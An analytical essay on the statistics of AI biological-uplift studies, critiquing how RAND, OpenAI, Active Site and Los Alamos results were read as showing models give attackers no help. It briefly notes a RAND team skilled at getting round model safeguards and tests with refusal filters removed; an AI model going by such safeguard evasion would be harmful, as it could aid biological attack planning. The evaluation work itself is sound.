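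The same rule could seriously mislead in a safety test. In the invented study, which has 25 people per group, it gives a margin of about 1.66 points. The study's upper bound is 1.63, so it passes. The team could announce that scores with the model were "statistically equivalent" to scores without it, even though the same data could not rule out an uplift of 1 point.

The EMA rejects this approach for drug trials. When no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, it says, investigators should admit this and not adopt an "arbitrary achievable margin". This conflicts with Lakens's position less than it seems to, because Lakens mainly wants psychologists to say which effects their studies could rule out. For a claim that something is safe, the EMA is right, because a margin that depends on the budget doesn't reflect how much harm an effect would do.

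A team could also choose a margin after seeing the results, for example by finding reasons for a margin of 1.7 once it knows that the upper bound is 1.63. The EMA strongly discourages this because investigators can hardly ever prove that the data did not influence their choice. Publishing the margin in advance prevents this, but a team can still choose a generous margin. Readers can guard against both problems by checking the upper bound themselves.

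### Studies that could not have found a difference

In an ordinary significance test, carelessness usually works against the researchers. If participants ignore their instructions or the measurements miss what matters, the groups look more alike and the team is less likely to find the effect it hoped for. In an equivalence or non-inferiority test, looking alike is how a study succeeds, so the same defects can produce a false claim of safety. (Pure noise in the scores is less dangerous, because it widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass.)

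Suppose a model truly raises scores by 1.5 points, and a team with 69 people per group tests whether the uplift is below 1 point. If the team runs the study well, it will wrongly conclude that the uplift is below 1 point only about one time in 1,000. If half the control group secretly uses another AI model that helps just as much, the expected gap between the groups falls to 0.75 points, and the team will reach the wrong conclusion about 18% of the time. If the whole control group does so, the expected gap is zero and the team will reach the wrong conclusion 90% of the time. The p-values and intervals would look normal in either case. A task that is far too easy or far too hard can also shrink the gap and lead to the same error.

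Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. An FDA regulation from 1985 notes that similar results for two drugs can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". For some conditions, including depression and insomnia, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The FDA therefore warns that a non-inferiority trial for one of these conditions may be uninformative, however narrow its confidence interval.

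The bioequivalence rules reduce this problem by having researchers test drugs under conditions likely to expose a difference. ICH recommends single doses and, for most products, fasting volunteers. If the label says a tablet can dissolve on the tongue with or without water, the volunteers take it without water, because that is the more demanding comparison. Researchers also check the volunteers' mouths to make sure they have swallowed the drug.

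A study can check its sensitivity more directly by including a comparison that ought to show a difference. The EMA considers a three-group trial of the new drug, an established drug and a placebo ideal on scientific grounds. If the established drug does not beat the placebo, the trial probably could not have detected a problem with the new drug either. An uplift study could similarly give a third group help from a human expert. If the expert's help raised scores and the model's did not, the finding about the model would be much more convincing than if neither did.

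Lakens thinks that even then, an experimenter who would like to find no effect can lower the quality of the data in every group, perhaps without meaning to. This can happen even when the experimenter doesn't know who is in which group. Sharing all the materials helps, because other researchers can then judge whether the experiment was well designed. If someone still doubts the result, he sees independent replication as the only solution.

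## The first studies of AI help with biological attack planning

In January 2024, the American policy research institute RAND and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, each published an experiment on whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help people plan a biological attack. Both experiments compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the results are out of date. Neither experiment could have shown that AI gave attackers no help, although many people interpreted the results that way.

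### RAND's twelve teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of three researchers to play attackers. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of group and a different aim, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had an unnamed language model, labeled LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan.

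Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of a plan's biological and operational feasibility scores, so a plan that was strong on one and weak on the other scored lower than a balanced plan with the same total.

| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
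|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and the teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Across both models, the teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64).

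The p-value of 0.87 for LLM A is weak evidence that the model made no difference, because it comes from comparing four plans with four others. The report gives no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the scores in the table. For LLM A, the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 2.0 points. An uplift of 2 points would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 5.5, roughly the difference on RAND's scale between a plan with significant flaws and one with modest or minor flaws. For both models together, the interval is about −1.2 to 0.8. That excludes an average uplift of a full point, but an attacker would presumably use whichever model was more helpful.

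Mouton and colleagues wrote that their study could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Both statements are somewhat optimistic. One point is about the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, so if the models had truly added 1 point, the result would have been non-significant about half the time. The observed difference was only 0.49 standard errors from zero. For a difference of that size to be significant, the standard error would have to be about a quarter as large, which takes about 16 times as many teams.

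Scores also varied widely between teams. RAND gave scenario 3 to three extra teams, all of which had a model. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers. The experts also did not formally discuss the third team's plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, three teams with the same model and scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. With so much variation between teams, four per condition was far too few to measure the effect of a model.

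### What RAND concluded

The report states its conclusion in several ways, some much stronger than others. It found "no statistically significant difference" in the viability of the plans, which is accurate. It also concluded that planning a biological attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models, which is a claim about the models themselves. But near the end, it states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

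Mouton and colleagues based the stronger claim on chat logs and interviews with the teams as well as the significance test. Most of the teams with LLM A complained that it refused to answer detailed questions, and the logs showed them going back to ordinary searches. One team said that the model "just saves time". No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory, and the researchers saw no output that gave a team important information it could not have found online.

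This is better evidence than a p-value of 0.64, but it has limits. Refusals show what a model's safeguards allow, and RAND did not test models without safeguards. Users' opinions of a model can also be misleading. The team that used LLM B in scenario 1 said it had obtained the information it needed, but then produced the worst plan of the original twelve.

The overall score also hides a difference between the two kinds of feasibility. The teams with LLM A equalled or beat the internet-only team on operational feasibility in all four scenarios, by 0.88 points on average (p = 0.14), but scored 0.50 points lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.68). Neither difference is significant, and with so many comparisons one of them could easily look interesting by chance. But the study left open whether LLM A helped with the operational side of a plan.

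### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger experiment on individuals. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one.

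Each participant attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that this might only mean that language models write longer answers. There was no sign of an effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

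OpenAI ran a separate one-sided test for each measure, task and group of participants, and found no significant differences after Bonferroni correction. OpenAI does not give the corrected threshold, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so each may have needed a p-value below 0.001. The invented study with 25 people per group had only a 9% chance of detecting an uplift of half a standard deviation under the same correction. OpenAI acknowledged that its own study could detect "only very large effect sizes".

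According to a footnote, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote gives no p-value and does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" means there is an upper limit, but 0.88 points was an estimate, and the true uplift could well have been larger. If the footnote refers to the experts and their result was only just significant, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. A smaller p-value would narrow the interval, but its upper end would still be above 0.88. OpenAI had also not chosen a margin, and said it did not know how large an uplift would be dangerous, so it had no basis for calling any upper limit mild.

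The rest of the write-up is more careful than the summary. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase" experts' access to information about biological threats. It said the study might understate the model's help, for reasons including that GPT-4 could not browse the web and that some people who had it did not use it. It also warned against relying on statistical significance, because standard methods mainly limit false positives, while in a safety test false negatives are "potentially much more costly".

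### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the study should leave people "more worried than comforted". He offered three main objections and two calculations, some stronger than others.

His objection to the Bonferroni correction is mostly right. He wrote that the correction suits a search through many outcomes with no particular hypothesis, but that here there was an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have addressed that hypothesis more directly than 50 tests, and according to the footnote it would have been significant. But OpenAI did not announce a primary outcome in advance, and it measured four other things besides accuracy. Selecting total accuracy after seeing the results is the kind of choice that corrections are meant to guard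 against. This worry is mild because accuracy is the most natural choice, but only a p-value well below 0.05 would remove it.

Marcus also quotes a friend's prediction that a more sophisticated test would "almost certainly" show a "massively significant" effect. OpenAI released its data, but Marcus does not report running such a test. OpenAI named its statistical tests in the appendix, contrary to his complaint, but he is right that it gave no p-values for the differences in average accuracy.

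He was also right that the samples were small, as OpenAI had admitted. But he doubted there would be "any question about significance" with a bigger sample, which assumes that the true effect is about as large as the observed one. A larger study would have a smaller standard error, but its estimate might also be closer to zero. By the same reasoning, a much larger version of RAND's study would find that language models make attack plans significantly worse, which few people would accept.

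Marcus's third objection was that "you can't prove a null hypothesis". It is true that no study can prove an uplift of exactly zero, but that would apply even to a study of a million people. He made a better point a few sentences later, when he said that OpenAI had not shown the absence of an *important* relationship. The study set no margin for how large an uplift would be important, and it had too few participants to rule out much.

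Marcus first looked at the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had picked as a cause for concern. On all five tasks, more experts reached that level with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens one time in 32, or about 3%, and called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The five results are not independent, as coin flips are, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few more of the best biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task, even with a useless model. The size of this effect depends on how strongly people's scores on different tasks are correlated. If the correlation between any two tasks were 0.2, a group with a useless model would lead on all five about 8% of the time. If it were 0.5, the figure would be about 17%. Scores on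 similar tests usually have some positive correlation, so the real figure is probably above 5%. The pattern is mild evidence that GPT-4 helped, but it is weaker than Marcus's calculation suggests.

For his second calculation, Marcus picked out a single task on which 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. Five experts reached the threshold in total. If GPT-4 made no difference and those five would have done so anyway, the chance that at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group is:

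(12,650 × 25 + 53,130) / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17

This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is based on the same kind of counting as the tea-tasting experiment. The numerator is the number of ways to choose five people with at least four from the GPT-4 group, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any five of the 50 people. A difference this large would be unremarkable even if Marcus had chosen the task in advance, and he had several tasks to choose from.

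The same numbers don't justify reassurance either. The observed difference was 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 31. So GPT-4 might have made no difference on this task, or it might have brought nearly a third of the experts up to the level that concerned OpenAI. Marcus rightly asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single test, registered in advance and without a Bonferroni correction.

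### How other people retold the results

RAND was the first to overstate its own findings. Its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and that the results suggest that today's models "do not increase the operational risk". The newsletter left out the study's concession that it could not disprove the existence of risk.

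On the same day, a post appeared on the forum LessWrong titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* (2024). Someone who saw only the title would probably take "finds no effect" to mean that there was no effect. OpenAI also described RAND's result loosely. It wrote that Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models do not increase access to information, but they had measured the viability of plans.

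Journalists and newsletters then did much the same to OpenAI's study:

- Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* turned an uncertain gain in accuracy into a conclusion about risk.
- Quartz began its article by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. Further down, it quoted OpenAI's view that the model may increase experts' access to information.
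- *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the model "no more risky than online search", although it also reported the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points.
- VentureBeat wrote that the researchers had concluded that models like GPT-4 do not pose a substantial risk. It also reported a slight increase in accuracy for the students only, when the experts had gained more.

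Some of the coverage was better. Anders (2024) at least kept the direction of the estimate in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, though that headline presents a slight uplift as established. The Verge noticed the footnote about total accuracy, but confused the size of an effect with its probability in its headline, *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. A small uplift for everyone is a very different risk from a small chance of a large uplift, and OpenAI had estimated only the average.

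In a more careful assessment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Matthew Walsh (2024) thought neither study was conclusive and both might have overstated their findings, because RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only access to information. He pointed out that the results might not apply to other models or scenarios, and that RAND had not named the models it used.

Walsh also criticised the scoring in OpenAI's study. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the task, so a person who knew nearly everything could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. If GPT-4 mainly helped people with later steps, the scores might not have shown it. He recommended comparing what people had written as well as their scores.

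Walsh also made some mistakes. He wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI claimed this only for total accuracy in the footnote. He also thought OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, when each task involved a different process and biological agent. These mistakes do not affect his main conclusion, which the width of the confidence intervals supports.

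Academic reviews have mostly been more cautious in their wording, but they also contain errors. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) correctly lists both studies as finding "no statistically significant uplift". It then says that every study that made a comparison with internet access found a non-significant *increase* in risk, although RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes both results correctly, OpenAI's as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift" and RAND's as no statistically significant difference.

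### After 2024

OpenAI did not treat the question as settled. In June 2025, it warned that its next models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, even when used by people with no scientific background (Fortune, 2025). At the end of that year, RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which had the opposite message to RAND's 2024 newsletter. They argued that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security.

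Some later experiments have measured large uplifts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the two 2024 studies beside a trial in which scores were 2.53 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and a study of 57 novices whose accuracy rose 4.16-fold with several newer models. In the paper's own trial, with 527 teams, overall uplift was below the paper's threshold of concern, and biology was the area of least concern. These results do not show that the 2024 studies missed a real effect, because the models were different. But anyone who had read those studies as evidence that language models cannot help with such tasks would not have expected the larger results.

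Developers still draw the same inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of whether an early version of the Beam model helps novices plan a biological attack more than another model, Kimi K3, does. The result was not statistically significant. The report mentions the small sample and an outlier, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A trial that compares two models could not show this even if the sample were large and the scores were equal, because both models might help novices a great deal.

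## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices

RAND and OpenAI had asked people to write plans and answer questions. In summer 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. But it did set a fairly useful upper limit of about 7 in 100 on how many extra novices the models helped to finish.

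### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

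Participants then worked alone in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that stand in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. They had to find their own methods, choose the right materials from a long inventory and work out how to use the equipment, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring RNA.

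The trial was much better protected against error than the 2024 studies. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team lowered the threshold for success on one task after the laboratory work had finished, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a model. Software blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, and only 4 of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, so secret AI use in the internet group probably doesn't explain the result.

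### Nine people finished

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of them in the model group. If the models made no difference and the same nine would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the model group about 76% of the time, which is the trial's one-sided p-value (0.759).

The completion rate was 5.2% in the model group and 6.6% in the internet group, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With two more finishers, the model group's completion rate would have been 18% higher than the internet group's instead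 of 21% lower.

The team had expected far more people to finish. It assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and when few people succeed, even a large trial gives little information about what made them succeed. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, which is a completion rate of 17%, about 2.6 times the internet group's.

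Hong and colleagues therefore recalculated the power using the internet group's actual completion rate, 6.6%. They expressed the possible effects as odds ratios. The odds of finishing are the number of people who finish divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio of 2 means that the models double those odds. That would raise the completion rate to about 12%, and an odds ratio of 3 would raise it to about 17%. The trial had about 36% power to detect the first effect and 73% power to detect the second. Even these figures look too high, because the exact test that the trial used is strict when successes are rare. With that test, the power is about 23% and 58%. For 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds, the trial would have needed more than 400 people per group.

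Calculating power after a study has a bad name, but this calculation is legitimate. Hoenig and Heisey objected to "observed power", which takes the effect itself from the data. Hong and colleagues took just the internet group's completion rate from the data, and asked how often a trial like theirs would detect effects that they named. They would have made the same calculation beforehand if they had known how hard the tasks were. It explains why the trial was weak, though readers still need the interval to see which effects the result left open. (The likelihood ratio is no more decisive. The counts are about 2.4 times as probable if the models did nothing as if they doubled the odds.)

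### A possible doubling, or seven in a hundred

The trial looks more informative when the result is expressed as a difference in percentage points. The completion rate was 1.4 points lower with the models. The usual rough interval starts from the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 points gives an interval from about −9 to 6 points.

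With four finishers in one group and five in the other, this method is unreliable. It assumes that the difference follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when successes are this rare, and it estimates the variation from the same few people. If nobody in either group had finished, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, as if the trial had proved that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which calculates a suitable interval for each group's completion rate and then combines the two. It gives an interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points. The correction is small, but it raises the upper end, which matters most for safety.

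So the trial is evidence against the models having helped more than about 7 extra novices in 100 to finish, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled the completion rate. Both can be true because so few novices finished without the models. For example, if the true completion rates were 3% without the models and 7% with them, the models would have multiplied the rate by 2.3 but helped only 4 extra novices in 100 to finish.

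The choice of scale also determines whether the trial contradicted people's expectations. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. These were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
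|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every difference these groups expected lies above the trial's interval for the difference, but every ratio they expected lies inside its interval for the ratio. These differences and ratios compare median forecasts, so they may not match what any one forecaster expected. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish with a model's help, but they may have been right about how much the models multiplied people's chances.

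The better scale depends on the purpose. The difference in percentage points is better for estimating how many people like these participants would gain the ability to do this work in eight weeks. But it may be a poor guide to the effect on people who are more likely to succeed on their own. If 20% of a more capable group would finish without help, doubling their chances would add 20 points, and a trial in which hardly anyone finished cannot rule out such a doubling.

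### Signs that the models helped

The rest of the data lean towards the models having helped. The model group did better on four of the five tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
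| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The best evidence that the models helped is for cell culture (growing cells), where success rates were 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The difference of 13.6 points was not significant, but its interval runs from −1.8 to 28.1, so most of the effects compatible with the data are benefits, some of them large. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

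These three results come from the same people doing the same task, so they don't count as separate confirmations. Hong and colleagues also tested several other outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. They write that access to the models "did improve" performance on cell culture. This is probably true, but the evidence doesn't quite justify stating it so flatly.

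The model group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps, like the tasks in Marcus's coin-flip argument about OpenAI's study, are not independent. Anyone who reached the last step of a task had passed all the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to how far each person got on each task. The probability that AI access helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four main tasks. When an analysis starts from weak assumptions, as this one did, this probability is usually close to one minus the one-sided p-value, so these figures correspond to one-sided p-values of very roughly 0.19 to 0.04. They favour some benefit but do not show that it was large.

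Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus. In the model group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture, compared with 42 in the internet group. Of these, 26% in the model group and 21% in the internet group went on to produce the virus. About half of the model group's apparent advantage in virus production therefore came from its greater success at cell culture.

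### Pooling the five tasks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together in a single Bayesian model. The model accounted for differences in ability between participants and pulled each task's estimated effect towards the average across tasks, so the estimates for tasks with few successes drew on data from the others. For a "typical" task of this kind, AI access multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

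The second estimate concerns the same outcome as the raw ratio of 0.79 but points in the opposite direction. The raw ratio depends only on the nine people who finished, while the pooled estimate also uses what everyone else achieved. The pooled estimate is therefore more informative if the models helped about equally on each task. But if the models were good at explaining cell culture and bad at DNA assembly, as the transcripts suggest, averaging the tasks could hide a weakness that stopped people from finishing.

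The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is another reason for caution, but they disclosed this and got similar pooled estimates from three alternative models. The most important point for safety is that the pooled interval narrowed mainly at the lower end, which rose from 0.24 to 0.69, while the upper end fell only from 2.62 to 2.35. Using all the data made it much less plausible that the models seriously hindered novices, but it did not rule out a twofold improvement.

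### How people read the result

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That conclusion is reasonable if "substantially" means by more than 7 percentage points, but not if a doubling would count as substantial. They had not set a margin in advance, so readers have to choose one. Active Site worded the conclusion more carefully in its summary, claiming "some confidence there was not a large effect" and adding that only a larger sample could estimate the effect precisely.

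Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and colleagues misread a non-significant result. They state that participants who used the models more "did not perform better", and treat this as an argument against a simple link between use and success. But the estimated odds of succeeding at cell culture were 39% higher for each standard deviation of extra use. The interval ran from 29% lower to 173% higher, so the analysis could hardly show whether or not such a link exists.

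The forecasters' response to the trial was more measured. Parry and colleagues had also asked them how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also expected that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, only 7% of the group using models would finish in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But if a repeat found that 25% finished with models and 5% without, they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%.

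Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gave the most favourable assessment of its value in a commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He called the result "very informative" because it surprised most of the experts, led several people to revise their estimates of risk "somewhat downwards", and established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

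His second reason is particularly good, because a trial can measure a success rate fairly well even when it measures the difference between two groups badly. The interval for the completion rate is about 3% to 14% in the internet group and about 2% to 13% in the model group. Someone who feared that a quarter of novices with a chatbot could do this work within eight weeks has good reason to lower that estimate. But this finding doesn't show how much of the model group's success was due to the model.

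Righetti also wrote that trials like this one measure a model's abilities combined with people's skill at using it, so they may underestimate what the model could do with other users, and that they "cannot be the sole basis for risk assessment". They are also slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposed running about two such trials a year to check whether the faster tests that companies use between them can be trusted.

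Some other readers went further than any of the authors and concluded from "no significant difference" that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous. The trial can't support this, because nobody involved had established how much uplift would be dangerous, and the interval includes effects that might be dangerous.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against part of this inference. It distinguishes "not much novice uplift" from "not much risk", mainly because experts may gain more from AI than novices do. It also lists the signs that the models helped with individual steps. But its title says that the models didn't help, a conclusion the trial is too weak to support, and someone who read only the title would not learn that a doubling was still possible.

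### Wrong advice from the models

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They wanted to know whether the novices had failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave them bad advice.

They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, the only one on which the model group did worse. Participants first had to work out on a computer which materials to combine and how, before doing anything by hand. According to the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

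But many of those 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. In the model group, 27 people had used the wrong materials, including four whom the trial had already coded as wrong, and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original coding implied.

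Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, and they report that models from 2026 no longer make several of them. This is a good reason not to treat the trial as proof that text can't make up for a lack of laboratory skill. A model that explains one step well and gets the next one wrong can considerably change what people do without changing the final completion rate.

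Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the other participants would have done with the right materials. The 29 who got that far may also have been more capable to begin with. People searching the internet also chose wrong materials, so counting errors in the model group alone can't show that the models lowered anyone's chances. Hong and colleagues, although they used the looser coding, found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

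The title of this analysis also assumes that there was no uplift. Explaining why the models failed can make the failure seem better established than it is. The models probably gave damaging advice, but they may still have helped novices overall.

The participants' behaviour suggests other reasons the benefit might have been limited. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

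### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller laboratory study appeared two months before the Active Site trial. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. Each person had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

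On the first attempt, three of the five people in the model group finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After both attempts, four people in the model group and three in the internet group had finished. Tests of the samples confirmed the protein for three people in the model group and two in the internet group.

These numbers can look like a large uplift or almost none, depending on which attempt a reader picks. For the first attempt, the difference is 40 percentage points, but the one-sided p-value is 0.26 and the interval runs from about −16 to 73 points. With one success in the internet group, the difference would have been significant only if all five people in the model group had succeeded.

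Romero-Severson and colleagues said that the study did not have enough power and called the results "consistent with" uplift. The results are also consistent with no uplift and with the model hindering people. Staff had helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the two groups, and the task was easy enough that most people could finish it without AI. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, since almost nobody could finish its core tasks with or without AI.

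From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed descriptions of how people use AI and where they go wrong. Such descriptions can reveal problems that a p-value would not. While designing the study, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

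But watching someone succeed with a model doesn't show whether that person would have succeeded without it, so measuring uplift still requires a comparison. The variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better. They suggest that a group of at least 100 might be a reasonable start for detecting a kind of success that occurs 1% of the time, though more than a third of groups of 100 would contain no such success.

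## What a finding of no average difference leaves out

In the invented study with 2,500 people per group, the confidence interval for the true uplift was very narrow, from −0.09 to 0.13 points, so the model hardly changed the average score. That conclusion covers only one outcome, averaged over one group of people who used one model under one set of conditions. The much broader claim that having the model makes no difference to what people can do could be false even if the average uplift were exactly zero.

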